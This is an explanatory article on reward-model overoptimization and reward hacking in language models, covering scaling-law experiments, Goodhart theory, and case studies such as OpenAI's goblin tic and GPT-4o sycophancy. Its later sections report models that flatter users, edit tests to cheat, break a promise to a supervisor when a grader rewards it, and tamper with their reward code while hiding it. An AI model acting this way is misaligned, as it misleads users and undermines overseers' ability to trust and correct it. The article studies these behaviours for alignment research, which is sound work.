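Overoptimization is training or selection that keeps raising the reward model's score while true quality falls. To measure it, researchers need to know the true quality of a very large number of answers, and having people judge them all would be expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores, the gold reward, as true quality.

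The gold model had 6 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues generated 100,000 pairs of answers and marked the one with the higher gold reward in each pair as preferred. They used 90 percent of the pairs to train proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and kept the rest for testing. The proxy models learned from the gold model's preferences, as an ordinary reward model learns from people's. The researchers then optimized answers against a proxy model and scored the results with the gold model. The main policy was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters that had already learned from human demonstrations.

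They compared two ways of optimizing. Reinforcement learning changed the policy's parameters, and most runs used no KL penalty. Best-of-n left the policy unchanged, drew n answers from it and kept the one with the highest proxy score. The divergence that best-of-n produces depends only on n and equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000.

If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these two formulas describe the average gain in gold reward:

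best-of-n: d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy model. Roughly, a is the benefit of optimizing and b is the rate at which the proxy model's errors reduce that benefit. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. The gain returns to zero at twice the peak's distance d with best-of-n, and at 2.7 times that distance with reinforcement learning, where quality therefore falls more slowly than it rose.

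Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores, which kept rising roughly in proportion to d.

Larger proxy models did better. In the fits for reinforcement learning, *a* was the same for proxy models of every size, and only *b* changed, falling as the models grew. Training on more comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000, because proxy models trained on fewer hardly beat chance. Using four times as many different comparisons raised the gold reward substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons made no difference to it.

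#### Noise and unfamiliar answers

Some of the gap between proxy score and gold reward is regression to the mean. Suppose the proxy score is the sum of true quality and independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting for a high score then selects equally for quality and noise, so only half of the gain in score is an increase in quality. But true quality still goes up, so this kind of noise can't explain why the gold reward eventually falls.

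Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to proxy models that fail on unfamiliar answers, for example by continuing to favor longer answers beyond the lengths found in the training data. They had seen optimized policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and results for individual prompts are more erratic. One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 answers, a small proxy model gave its highest score to "A sponge", which had a gold reward of 0.48. Out of 100, the highest-scoring answer was about a tornado and had a gold reward of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was about a pothole and had a gold reward of 0.55. The gold model is also a reward model with errors of its own, since it scored the pothole answer above the correct one, a sponge.

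The experiment's main limitation is that it measures how far a proxy model departs from its source of labels, but not how far those labels depart from what people want. If annotators choose answers that merely look good, optimization can exploit that error too, and Gao and colleagues note that their setup doesn't capture this.

#### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning produced a much larger KL divergence from the reference policy than best-of-n did for the same change in gold reward. Best-of-n searches close to the reference policy, and its divergence grows with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the result of the last, and without a penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that divergence may be unrelated to reward, so Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare the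 two methods.

The methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy score. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy score for the same gain in gold reward, but it reached a higher peak gold reward.

The optimization method can matter. In the four-answer example, best-of-3, which picks the highest-scoring of three answers, is right 77 percent of the time, while the KL-penalized policy peaks at 58 percent. Both best-of-3 and the policy at β = 2 give the long wrong answer 17 percent of the time, but best-of-3 gives the short wrong answer only 6 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for the policy. Best-of-n can't make any answer more than n times as common as before, however inflated its score. Its accuracy still falls at larger n, to 54 percent at n = 10 and 5 percent at n = 50.

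#### Policy size and the KL penalty

Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found little difference in how soon they exploited the reward model's errors. The larger policy started out better and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy score and gold reward was almost the same. The result held with both a small and a large proxy model. Two policy sizes are limited evidence, however, and the researchers believed that neither policy could deliberately manipulate its reward model. They warned that their curves might not hold for policies that could.

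Newer experiments partly support the finding. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies to answer medical and science questions. A language model called the verifier checked each answer against a list of criteria for that question. The verifier played the same role in training as a reward model, though it wasn't fitted to comparisons as reward models usually are. A panel of three stronger models judged the same answers, but its judgments weren't used in training.

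With a weak verifier, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's scores soon levelled off. Mahmoud and colleagues examined the criteria that the policy had just begun to get credit for. In medicine, the share of this new credit that all three panel members rejected grew from 39 to 65 percent during training. The starting share and the rise were about the same for policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. On an independent medical benchmark, the policy lost a quarter of its improvement between step 200 and step 450. With a much stronger verifier, the rejected share stayed between 15 and 21 percent, and the benchmark score was still rising at the end.

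By contrast, *SpecBench* (2026) found that more capable coding models had a smaller gap between their results on visible and hidden tests, although even the strongest had some gap. These models differed in much more than size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty. With a stronger penalty, training settled at a smaller divergence, but the gold reward at any given divergence was the same as without a penalty. The penalty therefore worked like stopping early, because it limited how far the policy moved towards the reward model's errors without steering it away from them. They had some evidence that this result depends on the training settings.

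Overoptimization can also occur without a separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that policies trained directly on comparisons degrade in a similar way.

### How much optimization the comparisons can support

If quality peaks and then falls, developers need to know when to stop. Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

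√(min(log M, K))

The formula comes from a simplified model in which every possible answer has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For each prompt, a random fraction p of the answers is admissible. The policy may use the comparisons to choose among the admissible answers, as long as it stays within its budget.

The policy's gain has two limits. With a KL budget of K, the gain can't exceed σ√(2K), even if the rewards are known exactly. The number of comparisons sets the second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are admissible for a given prompt. The comparisons contain no information about the remaining answers, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of these 2pM. The best of that many normal draws is at most about σ√(2 log(2pM)) above the mean. Aouad and colleagues also construct a set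 of comparisons with which a policy's gain comes within a constant factor of the smaller limit.

The useful KL budget therefore grows only logarithmically with the number of comparisons, so doubling the comparisons adds at most about 0.7. Staying below this budget wastes some of the information in the comparisons, while exceeding it risks overoptimization.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxy models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, sampled 600 answers to each and formed 300 pairs per prompt. They raised the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. They scored 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached for any n up to 8,192. They repeated this by reweighting the same answers by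 exp(r/β), which approximates the solution π*.

For the smallest proxy model, a line in √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80.3 percent for a line in √M and 57.1 percent for a line in M. Across ten combinations of proxy size, label noise and method, a line in √(log M) explained between 94.7 and 99.2 percent.

The evidence for strongly diminishing returns is therefore good, but the evidence for the square root is weaker. For the smallest model, a linear function of log M explained 99.0 percent of the variance, and with noisy labels it fitted slightly better than √(log M). The square root's advantage was clearer for the larger proxy models with noiseless labels.

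The fits also concern the peak's height, while the advice to developers is about its location. To calculate a budget from the formula, developers would need to know p, which describes how informative comparisons for one prompt are about another, and nobody measures p directly. The theory also explains a plateau better than a fall, because its best proxy model gives each answer the expected true reward given the data, and such a model doesn't, on average, overrate the answers it selects. Real reward models don't have this guarantee. The experiments used no human labels, and they trained no policy because both methods only selected or reweighted existing answers. Aouad and colleagues name using human labels and training a policy as next steps.

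### Low error on the training data is no guarantee

In a summary of their paper for the 2025 machine-learning conference ICML, Lukas Fluri and colleagues ask when a reward model's low average error on answers like those in its training data guarantees a good policy. They measure how bad a policy is by its regret, which is 0 for the best possible policy and 1 for the worst. They call a data distribution safe if every reward model whose average error on it is below some threshold leads to an optimized policy with low regret.

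If every possible answer has some chance of appearing in the data, a small enough error in the reward model guarantees low regret. But the error has to be smaller than a bound proportional to the probability of the rarest answer. Language models can write so many different texts that this bound is far too small to reach.

If developers instead fix the threshold in advance, many realistic distributions are unsafe. A distribution is unsafe if some bad policy gives answers that are very rare in the data. A reward model can then give those answers enormous scores and still have a low average error, as long as it is accurate almost everywhere else. Fluri and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. The training data will contain many ordinary harmful answers with low scores, but hardly any in which a cat emoji replaces every space. A reward model could overrate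 harmful answers in that style with almost no effect on its measured accuracy, and there are a great many such styles.

The result extends to RLHF with a KL penalty if every prompt has at least one bad answer to which the reference policy gives a low enough probability. The formula for π* shows why the penalty doesn't help. Suppose that β = 1, that the reference policy gives one answer with a probability of one in a million, and that all other answers have equal scores. If the reward model mistakenly scores the rare answer 13.8 points higher than the others, that answer makes up half of the optimal policy's output, but the mistake adds only 0.000014 points to the reward model's average error. An answer with a probability of one in a billion needs a lead of 20.7 points to do the same, but adds only about 0.00000002 points to the average error.

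This worst-case result shows that a harmful reward model with low error exists, not that training is likely to produce one. Fluri and colleagues expect real networks to do better than the worst case, and leave open how many of the failures seen in practice have this cause. They also assume the policy is optimal for the reward model, but a real policy would normally have to write a one-in-a-million answer, or something that leads towards it, before training could make that answer more common. The theorem therefore shows that held-out accuracy is not a guarantee, but it doesn't estimate the risk in an ordinary training run.

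### When errors are heavy-tailed

A lead of 13.8 points is dangerous only if reward models make errors that large, which depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get bigger. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* by writing the reward model's score as true utility plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. Financial returns are a familiar example, while the normal distribution is light-tailed.

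If scores are heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies provably have an average score as high as one likes and a KL divergence from the reference policy as close to zero as one likes. Such a policy behaves almost exactly like the reference policy but occasionally gives an answer with an enormous score.

Suppose the probability of a score above t is 1/t³ for large t. A policy that raises the chance of a score above 1,000 from one in a billion to 0.5 percent increases its average score by at least about 5 points, with a KL divergence of only about 0.07. It can get the same gain with a divergence of about 0.001 by raising the chance of a score above 100,000 to 0.005 percent. If the probability instead falls exponentially, as e^(−t), raising the chance of a score above 1,000 to 0.5 percent requires a divergence of about 5, and aiming for still higher scores doesn't reduce the divergence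 needed for the same gain.

If the error is heavy-tailed and true utility is not, the occasional extreme scores come from errors. The policy then has a very high average score but is no more useful than the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Selecting only answers that score above a very high threshold has a similar effect under slightly stronger assumptions.

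If error and utility are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, utility instead grows without bound as the KL penalty weakens. Very high scores in this case tend to come from answers that are good as well as overrated.

To find out which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger one to score 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. The scores were mostly close to a normal distribution, although the larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. If a policy produced their best sequence 1 percent of the time, its KL divergence would exceed 13 and its average score would rise by less than 0.03. This suggests light tails, but the search covered a tiny part of the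 possible texts and the two models are now old. Developers can rule out the heavy-tailed case by capping the score, though a cap could distort the reward where very large values are real.

Light tails don't prevent overoptimization. Gao and colleagues observed it, and it occurs in the four-answer example even though scores there can't exceed 3. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because errors and utility are not independent. They give an example in which the errors average zero at every level of utility but occur only in mediocre answers. The highest scores then belong to mediocre answers whose errors raised their scores, so selecting for high scores yields no improvement. Similarly, the only inflated score in the four-answer example belongs to a wrong answer. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty can't by itself explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

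## What the policy has learned once the reward model is gone

Training moves a real policy towards the ideal solution π* through many small parameter updates, and the update rule affects which habits the policy acquires.

### How a score changes the policy

For each batch of scored answers, the algorithm moves the policy's parameters in the direction

average of (r(x, y) − b) · ∇ log π(y|x)

Here ∇ log π(y|x) is the change in the parameters that most quickly makes answer y more probable, and the baseline b is an estimate of the policy's usual score on this prompt. The update makes answers that score above the baseline more likely and those that score below it less likely. The expression, called a policy gradient, comes from differentiating the policy's average score. Subtracting the baseline makes the estimate less noisy without changing its average.

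*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) describes two common ways to set the baseline. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains an extra network to estimate it. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) avoids the need for that network by using the average score of several answers to the same prompt.

Suppose that four answers score 1, 2, 2 and 5. The best answer scores 2.5 points above the average of 2.5, so the update makes it more likely. This answer is long, opens with a compliment and compares a software bug to a goblin, and its single score does not show which part of the answer earned it. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so with the group average as the baseline, the update pushes up every token with the same weight.

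Over many prompts, most coincidences cancel out, because a feature unrelated to the score appears in low-scoring answers as often as in high-scoring ones. Features that regularly accompany high scores become more common. For the exact solution π*, as the KL penalty weakens, a feature's frequency changes with respect to 1/β at a rate equal to the covariance between the feature and the score among the policy's current answers. This covariance is positive if answers with the feature score higher on average than answers without it, whether the reward model responds to the feature itself or to something that tends to come with it.

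Suppose half of a policy's answers are playful, and the reward model gives one point to playful answers and none to the rest. Creature metaphors appear in 20 percent of the playful answers and 5 percent of the others, or 12.5 percent overall. Training that makes every answer playful raises the share with creature metaphors to 20 percent, although the reward model gives no points for them. In this idealized case, the share stops rising there. If the reward model also gives half a point for a creature metaphor, the share keeps rising towards 100 percent. A real network may not stop at 20 percent even without that half point, because the same parameters affect both the tone and the metaphors.

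The covariance also helps explain why habits can be hard to remove. If every sampled answer has a feature, the scores provide no comparison between answers with and without it, so further training cannot directly reduce it, even if the developers have since corrected the reward.

### Three things a policy may learn

A policy that scores well may have learned to produce the feature that the reward model scores, to produce something that merely accompanied that feature, or to aim for the score itself by producing whatever it predicts will score well. All three can lead to the same answers throughout training.

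Suppose a reward model scores confident answers too highly, and confident answers in training usually contained bulleted lists. The table shows how three policies with the same training record might behave in new situations.

| What the policy learned | A question for which a list is out of place | Evidence that graders now prefer caution |
|---|---|---|
| To sound confident | Confident, without a list | Still confident |
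| To write lists | A list, perhaps not a confident one | Still a list |
| To get a high score | Whatever it expects to score well | Cautious |

Testing on inputs that have only one of the two features distinguishes the first two policies. Identifying the third requires changing what the policy believes about its grader while holding everything else fixed. Even then, a policy that wanted to help its users might also become more cautious, because it took the graders' preference as evidence of what users want.

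Game-playing agents provide clear examples of policies that learn to pursue something that accompanied reward in training. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes with keys and chests. Each chest took a key to open, and the agent got a reward only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so another key was always useful. When the researchers tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

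Even the rewarded feature can be ambiguous. In another maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line. When the agent later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it chose the gem 89 percent of the time. The training reward was correct, but it gave no reason to prefer colour to shape.

Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward generally works by strengthening the computations that led to it. In his example, reward for picking up trash strengthens whatever computations recognize trash and put it away. The trained agent then has those computations but need not care about reward. The policy-gradient formula supports the first step of this argument, since the score enters only as a weight on the update. The formula doesn't show what the strengthened computations do, and some of them might predict what a grader wants.

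### An agent and its evaluator with different goals

A policy and the network that evaluates it can also learn different proxies. Langosco and colleagues found this in CoinRun, the game in which an agent trained to reach a coin kept running to the right. They had trained the agent with PPO, which uses an "actor", which is the policy, and a "critic", which estimates how much reward the agent can expect from its current position onwards. PPO uses these estimates to calculate whether a move turned out better or worse than expected, and updates the policy accordingly.

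The researchers first measured the critic's value estimates on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The researchers also calculated which parts of the image most affected the estimate, and found that the wall at the end mattered at least as much as the coin. The critic had apparently learned to assign a high value to being next to the end wall.

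Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. In a typical run, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall and fell as the agent moved on. An actor that shared the critic's proxy would have stopped at the wall, or come back after passing through. The researchers describe the actor's goal as a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

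During training, the game ended at the coin and the agent never got past the wall, so the actor could learn "move right" and the critic could learn "the wall is valuable" without the two ever conflicting.

However, a critic only predicts the reward that the game will supply, whereas a reward model supplies the reward itself. In CoinRun that reward was correct, and the actor and critic learned from it at the same time. A chatbot's reward model is usually fixed before the policy begins to train. If the policy moves away from outputs that the reward model scores highly, its reward falls and the next updates push it back. Lasting differences between the two can therefore occur only on inputs that training doesn't cover, such as unusual requests after release. The experiment shows that a policy doesn't always adopt the proxy of a learned evaluator that helped train it, but it doesn't show how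 often policies differ from reward models in this way. Chatbot training with PPO uses a critic as well as a reward model, so a proxy can also arise in the critic.

### When the right answer was always A

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, produced a similar failure in language models. They turned 1,266 school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions with four options and always put the correct answer at A. They used GRPO to train ten models with half a billion to 14 billion parameters. A program rewarded the right letter and the required format. Because A was always correct, none of the rewards was wrong. For comparison, they trained the same models on the same questions with the options shuffled.

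The test had 135 new problems with shuffled options. After biased training, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99 percent of the time and got 26 percent right, about the same as guessing. The version trained on shuffled options got 67 percent right. Biased training lowered Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy from 82 to 31 percent and raised its share of A answers from 26 to 94 percent.

Many of the models could still do the mathematics. In one problem, the model had to find the difference in price between juice boxes costing $9 and $11. Qwen2.5-3B correctly worked out $2, which was option D, and then answered A. An AI judge found that in 66 percent of this model's test answers, the reasoning supported the correct solution but the chosen option was wrong. The figure was 19 percent under a stricter check, which only compared the final number in the reasoning with the correct one. After training on shuffled options,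 the two figures were 6 percent and zero.

The order of the training stages may have contributed to this split. The models first practised giving only a letter, then a letter followed by reasoning, and only in the last stage reasoning followed by a letter. They could therefore have learned to choose A before the stage in which they reasoned first. The program never rewarded agreement between the reasoning and the letter, so the reward would not have corrected this later. Mishra and colleagues didn't test the effect of the order separately.

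The habit carried over to other subjects. On 50 MMLU questions about topics such as biology and management, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 77 percent of the time on average, compared with 27 percent after shuffled training. The researchers also asked the model to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. It chose killing in 84 percent of 50 samples when that was option A and never when the options were swapped, so it had learned to prefer the option's position rather than murder itself.

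The larger Qwen models, however, kept high accuracy after the same biased training. Mishra and colleagues caution against attributing this to size alone, because susceptibility differed between model families and even between repeated runs. A model that already solves most of the problems has less to gain from the shortcut, which may be part of the explanation.

They then trained the biased models for another 200 steps on shuffled questions. For Qwen2.5-3B, the judge now labeled less than 1 percent of answers as correct reasoning with a wrong choice. Qwen2.5-1.5B recovered only partly. Two of its three training runs still chose A on about 84 percent of the MMLU questions, and the model still picked killing 70 percent of the time when it was listed as option A. Slow recovery is expected when a policy rarely chooses anything but A. If it chooses A 99 percent of the time, only about 8 percent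 of groups of eight sampled answers contain another letter. In the other groups, all eight answers are A and get the same correctness score, so that part of the reward provides no training signal.

The experiment used an extreme correlation and small tests outside mathematics, so its percentages are weak evidence about ordinary training. It also doesn't fully distinguish choosing A out of habit from choosing A to get a high score, since a policy that believed graders always wanted A would also choose it. The juice-box answer looks more like a habit, because its reasoning contains nothing about graders or rewards.

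### The goblins in ChatGPT

In ordinary training, many rewards act on a policy at once, and developers may notice a habit long before they find its source. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 29, 2026) traces one such habit in its models, which had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors.

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company was checking its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked for the check to include them. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175 percent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" had risen 52 percent. The increases didn't seem alarming at the time.

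GPT-5.4 brought a larger increase in mentions of goblins and the first clue to the cause. ChatGPT users could choose a personality called "Nerdy", which instructed the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. This personality accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT responses but 66.7 percent of mentions of goblins. Responses with this personality therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses did.

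The instructions explained part of this, but OpenAI suspected that training had amplified it. The company used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". One reward signal, designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, stood out because it tended to score the answers with those words higher in 76.2 percent of the audited datasets.

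The comparison used answers to the same task, but those answers could differ in more than whether they mentioned goblins. Answers with goblins were probably also more playful, which the signal was meant to reward. OpenAI concludes that it had unknowingly given particularly high rewards to creature metaphors. The published figure is also consistent with a signal that rewarded playfulness and so gave higher scores to answers with creatures. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing equally playful answers that differ only in the creature. OpenAI doesn't say whether the signal came from a reward model trained on comparisons or from another kind of grader.

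The habit then spread to prompts where this signal played no part. OpenAI tracked the creature words during training, with and without the Nerdy instructions. As the words became more common in answers with the instructions, their frequency rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without them. This would be expected if training had strengthened a single tendency that affects both kinds of answer, because doubling the odds of a rare word roughly doubles its frequency, whether it starts at one answer in fifty or one in five thousand.

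Tics also spread because developers often use a model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which another model learns to imitate them. If the answers contain a tic, the next model learns it without being rewarded for it, produces it more often, and may pass it on through its own answers. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

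OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of the creatures in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. OpenAI also removed the reward signal from training and filtered out data with creature words, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. OpenAI never released that model with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without the personality. Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tested the model in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress the mentions.

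That instruction changed the model's output but not what it had learned, and the company published a command that lets Codex users remove the instruction. The habit's persistence in GPT-5.5 shows that withdrawing a personality does not remove a habit that has spread beyond it. GPT-5.5 could have acquired the habit from the reward or from imitation, so we can't tell from its persistence how much each contributed.

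A learned style explains this spread better and more simply than an attempt to score well does. If the policy wrote about goblins only to satisfy the Nerdy reward, we wouldn't expect it to do so where that reward didn't apply.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

Flattery in GPT-4o had more serious consequences, and its cause is less certain. In its longer account of the update it withdrew in April 2025, OpenAI describes training with reward signals from several sources, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The trained model's behaviour depends on how much weight each signal has.

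OpenAI said the new signal from user ratings had probably amplified the flattery, but this signal was one of several changes. Others involved memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial when tested on its own. OpenAI had also seen memory make flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

A useful new reward signal can outweigh the main one, which OpenAI believed had kept flattery in check. Suppose the main signal subtracts one point for flattery and the signal from user ratings adds two. If the ratings have 30 percent of the weight, flattery lowers the total reward by 0.1 points. At 40 percent, flattery raises it by 0.2 points, so the policy gradient makes flattering answers more likely, though neither signal has changed. The signal from ratings may improve most other answers at either weight.

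OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gives a broader explanation. It says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A user may like a supportive answer today but be worse off after receiving many of them. If this explanation is right, predicting the next thumbs-up would have been the wrong target even if the predictions were perfect.

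OpenAI's tests did not prevent the release of a model that flattered users. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release check for flattery and went ahead. The user trial measured approval, including thumbs-up ratings, so it shared a bias with one of the training signals. A policy that had learned to please users would probably do well on it.

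On the Sunday after the release, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, to reduce the harm quickly. Restoring the earlier model then took about 24 hours. As with the goblins, new instructions could restrain the behaviour, but removing it required different parameters.

The evidence about the cause is weaker than in the goblin case, because neither statement compares the scores of flattering and plain answers to the same prompts or reports how a version trained without the ratings behaved.

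### Whether policies aim at the reward itself

A policy can flatter without having any concept of a grader. But language models are pretrained on text about reward models, graders and training, so a policy could work out what its grader rewards and act on that. If the resulting answers score well, the policy gradient strengthens this strategy along with everything else in those answers.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence so far. OpenAI collaborated on the study with Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. The paper defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adapts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. The grader may be a reward model in training, a scoring program in a test or a monitor after release.

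*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, describes a user asking a partly trained model for a random odd number, while a stray block of metadata mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. Such examples are suggestive, but the researchers picked them by hand. Telling a model what its grader rewards is also an unreliable test of reward-seeking, because capable models may recognize the test and adjust their behavior.

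#### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs by further training. They had a language model write thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, that described what different parties preferred. In one version, the grader rewarded list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python, and users preferred explicit loops. The other version reversed these preferences. The researchers trained one copy of a model on each version and compared the code the copies wrote. The documents never showed an AI system acting on these preferences, so the copies couldn't imitate one.

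The grader and another party had to have opposing preferences so that a model could not please both. In early trials, the researchers changed models' beliefs about only one party, and the models tended to infer that the others agreed. A model that believed the grader liked list comprehensions might therefore have written them to please the user.

They applied the method to four stages of a reinforcement learning run from the development of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models sided with the grader more often as the run progressed, whether it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. Their choices changed comparatively little when the conflict didn't involve the grader, so greater responsiveness to the documents in general doesn't alone explain the rise. The rise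 was clear on some tasks and small or uncertain on others.

In a further experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool but needed the tool to finish its task. In one version of the documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other version reversed this. The table shows how often the models broke the promise.

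| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two beliefs grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A similar pattern appeared in a task where the model could falsify regulatory reports. Before this extra training, the late model broke its promise about as often as in the first column, so the documents mainly made it more honest when they said that honesty was rewarded. Both versions of the documents made the early model break its promise much less often than it originally had, perhaps because so many documents about honesty made promises more salient.

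Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 percentage points before this training to 86 after it in the model based on gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in the one based on Kimi K2.5. None of the invented documents mentioned this kind of cheating, so the training had apparently taught the models something broader than how to edit test files.

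Højmark and colleagues summarize findings from Anthropic suggesting that a model can be aware of a grader without mentioning it. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs of this awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. For Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of a grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training, so the representation was contributing to the reward.

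#### What the evidence leaves open

These results count against a strong reading of Turner's argument, in which reinforcement learning would produce only fixed habits. They don't show that the models value reward for its own sake, because Højmark and colleagues' definition deliberately includes a model that seeks a grader's approval as a means to something else, such as avoiding further modification. Redwood Research's essay *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several nearby motivations are at least as plausible as a desire for reward, and that their risks differ.

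Reading models' written reasoning has not settled what they have learned. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that reasoning about rewards and oversight had increased during o3's capabilities training. However, the models showed no sign of being generally malicious, and they rarely succeeded in exploiting the reward in that part of training. It was often impossible to tell from what they wrote why they misbehaved in tests.

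The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites Thaman's finding that 72 percent of reward-hacking episodes include an explicit rationale, often one that presents the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. A model that reasons this way may be trying to complete the task as the tests define it. That goal is closer to the reward than to the developer's intention, but it differs from the goal of getting a high reward score.

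Direct interference with the reward has been rare even under encouraging conditions. In Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), a model trained on a series of tasks with increasingly serious opportunities to cheat, starting with political flattery. When it was then given access to a copy of the code that calculated its reward, it tampered with the code in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14 percent, and tried to hide this in seven. A model without this training never tampered in 100,000 trials. Anthropic had told the model that it was in training and given it a private space for planning, so the result shows that tampering is possible but doesn't estimate how often ordinary models would do it. Models have become far more capable since then.

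The o3 study is limited to a single training run and mostly short programming tasks. The researchers also had to refine their documents extensively before the method worked reliably. A small effect in a new model could therefore mean that the model takes little account of its grader or that the documents did not change its beliefs. Training on the documents might also have changed the models in other ways.

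The grader in the documents was an automatic code grader, not a reward model trained on people's comparisons. This could matter because a coding agent trains on many tasks, each with its own tests, so working out what the tests check is useful on almost all of them. A chatbot trained against one reward model with a constant bias towards length can score just as well by always writing more as by working out what the reward model favours. Simple habits are therefore still the more straightforward explanation for wordiness, flattery and goblins, although a chatbot that also trains on graded tasks might learn to model its graders there and then do the same in conversation.

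After release, a policy with a habit of flattery flatters whether or not anyone is scoring it. A policy that flatters because it expects a grader to reward flattery may stop if it concludes that nobody is grading, or that the grader wants something else. This second policy would be harder to test, since it could behave well whenever it recognized that it was being evaluated.

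## Changing one component at a time to find the fault

If a training pipeline produces a policy that writes overlong answers, researchers can look for the cause by changing one part of the pipeline and keeping the rest the same. They might train the same policy against a different reward model, or keep the reward model and strengthen the KL penalty. If the answers get shorter, the original version of the part they changed probably contributed to the fault, but if the answers stay too long, that version wasn't necessary for it.

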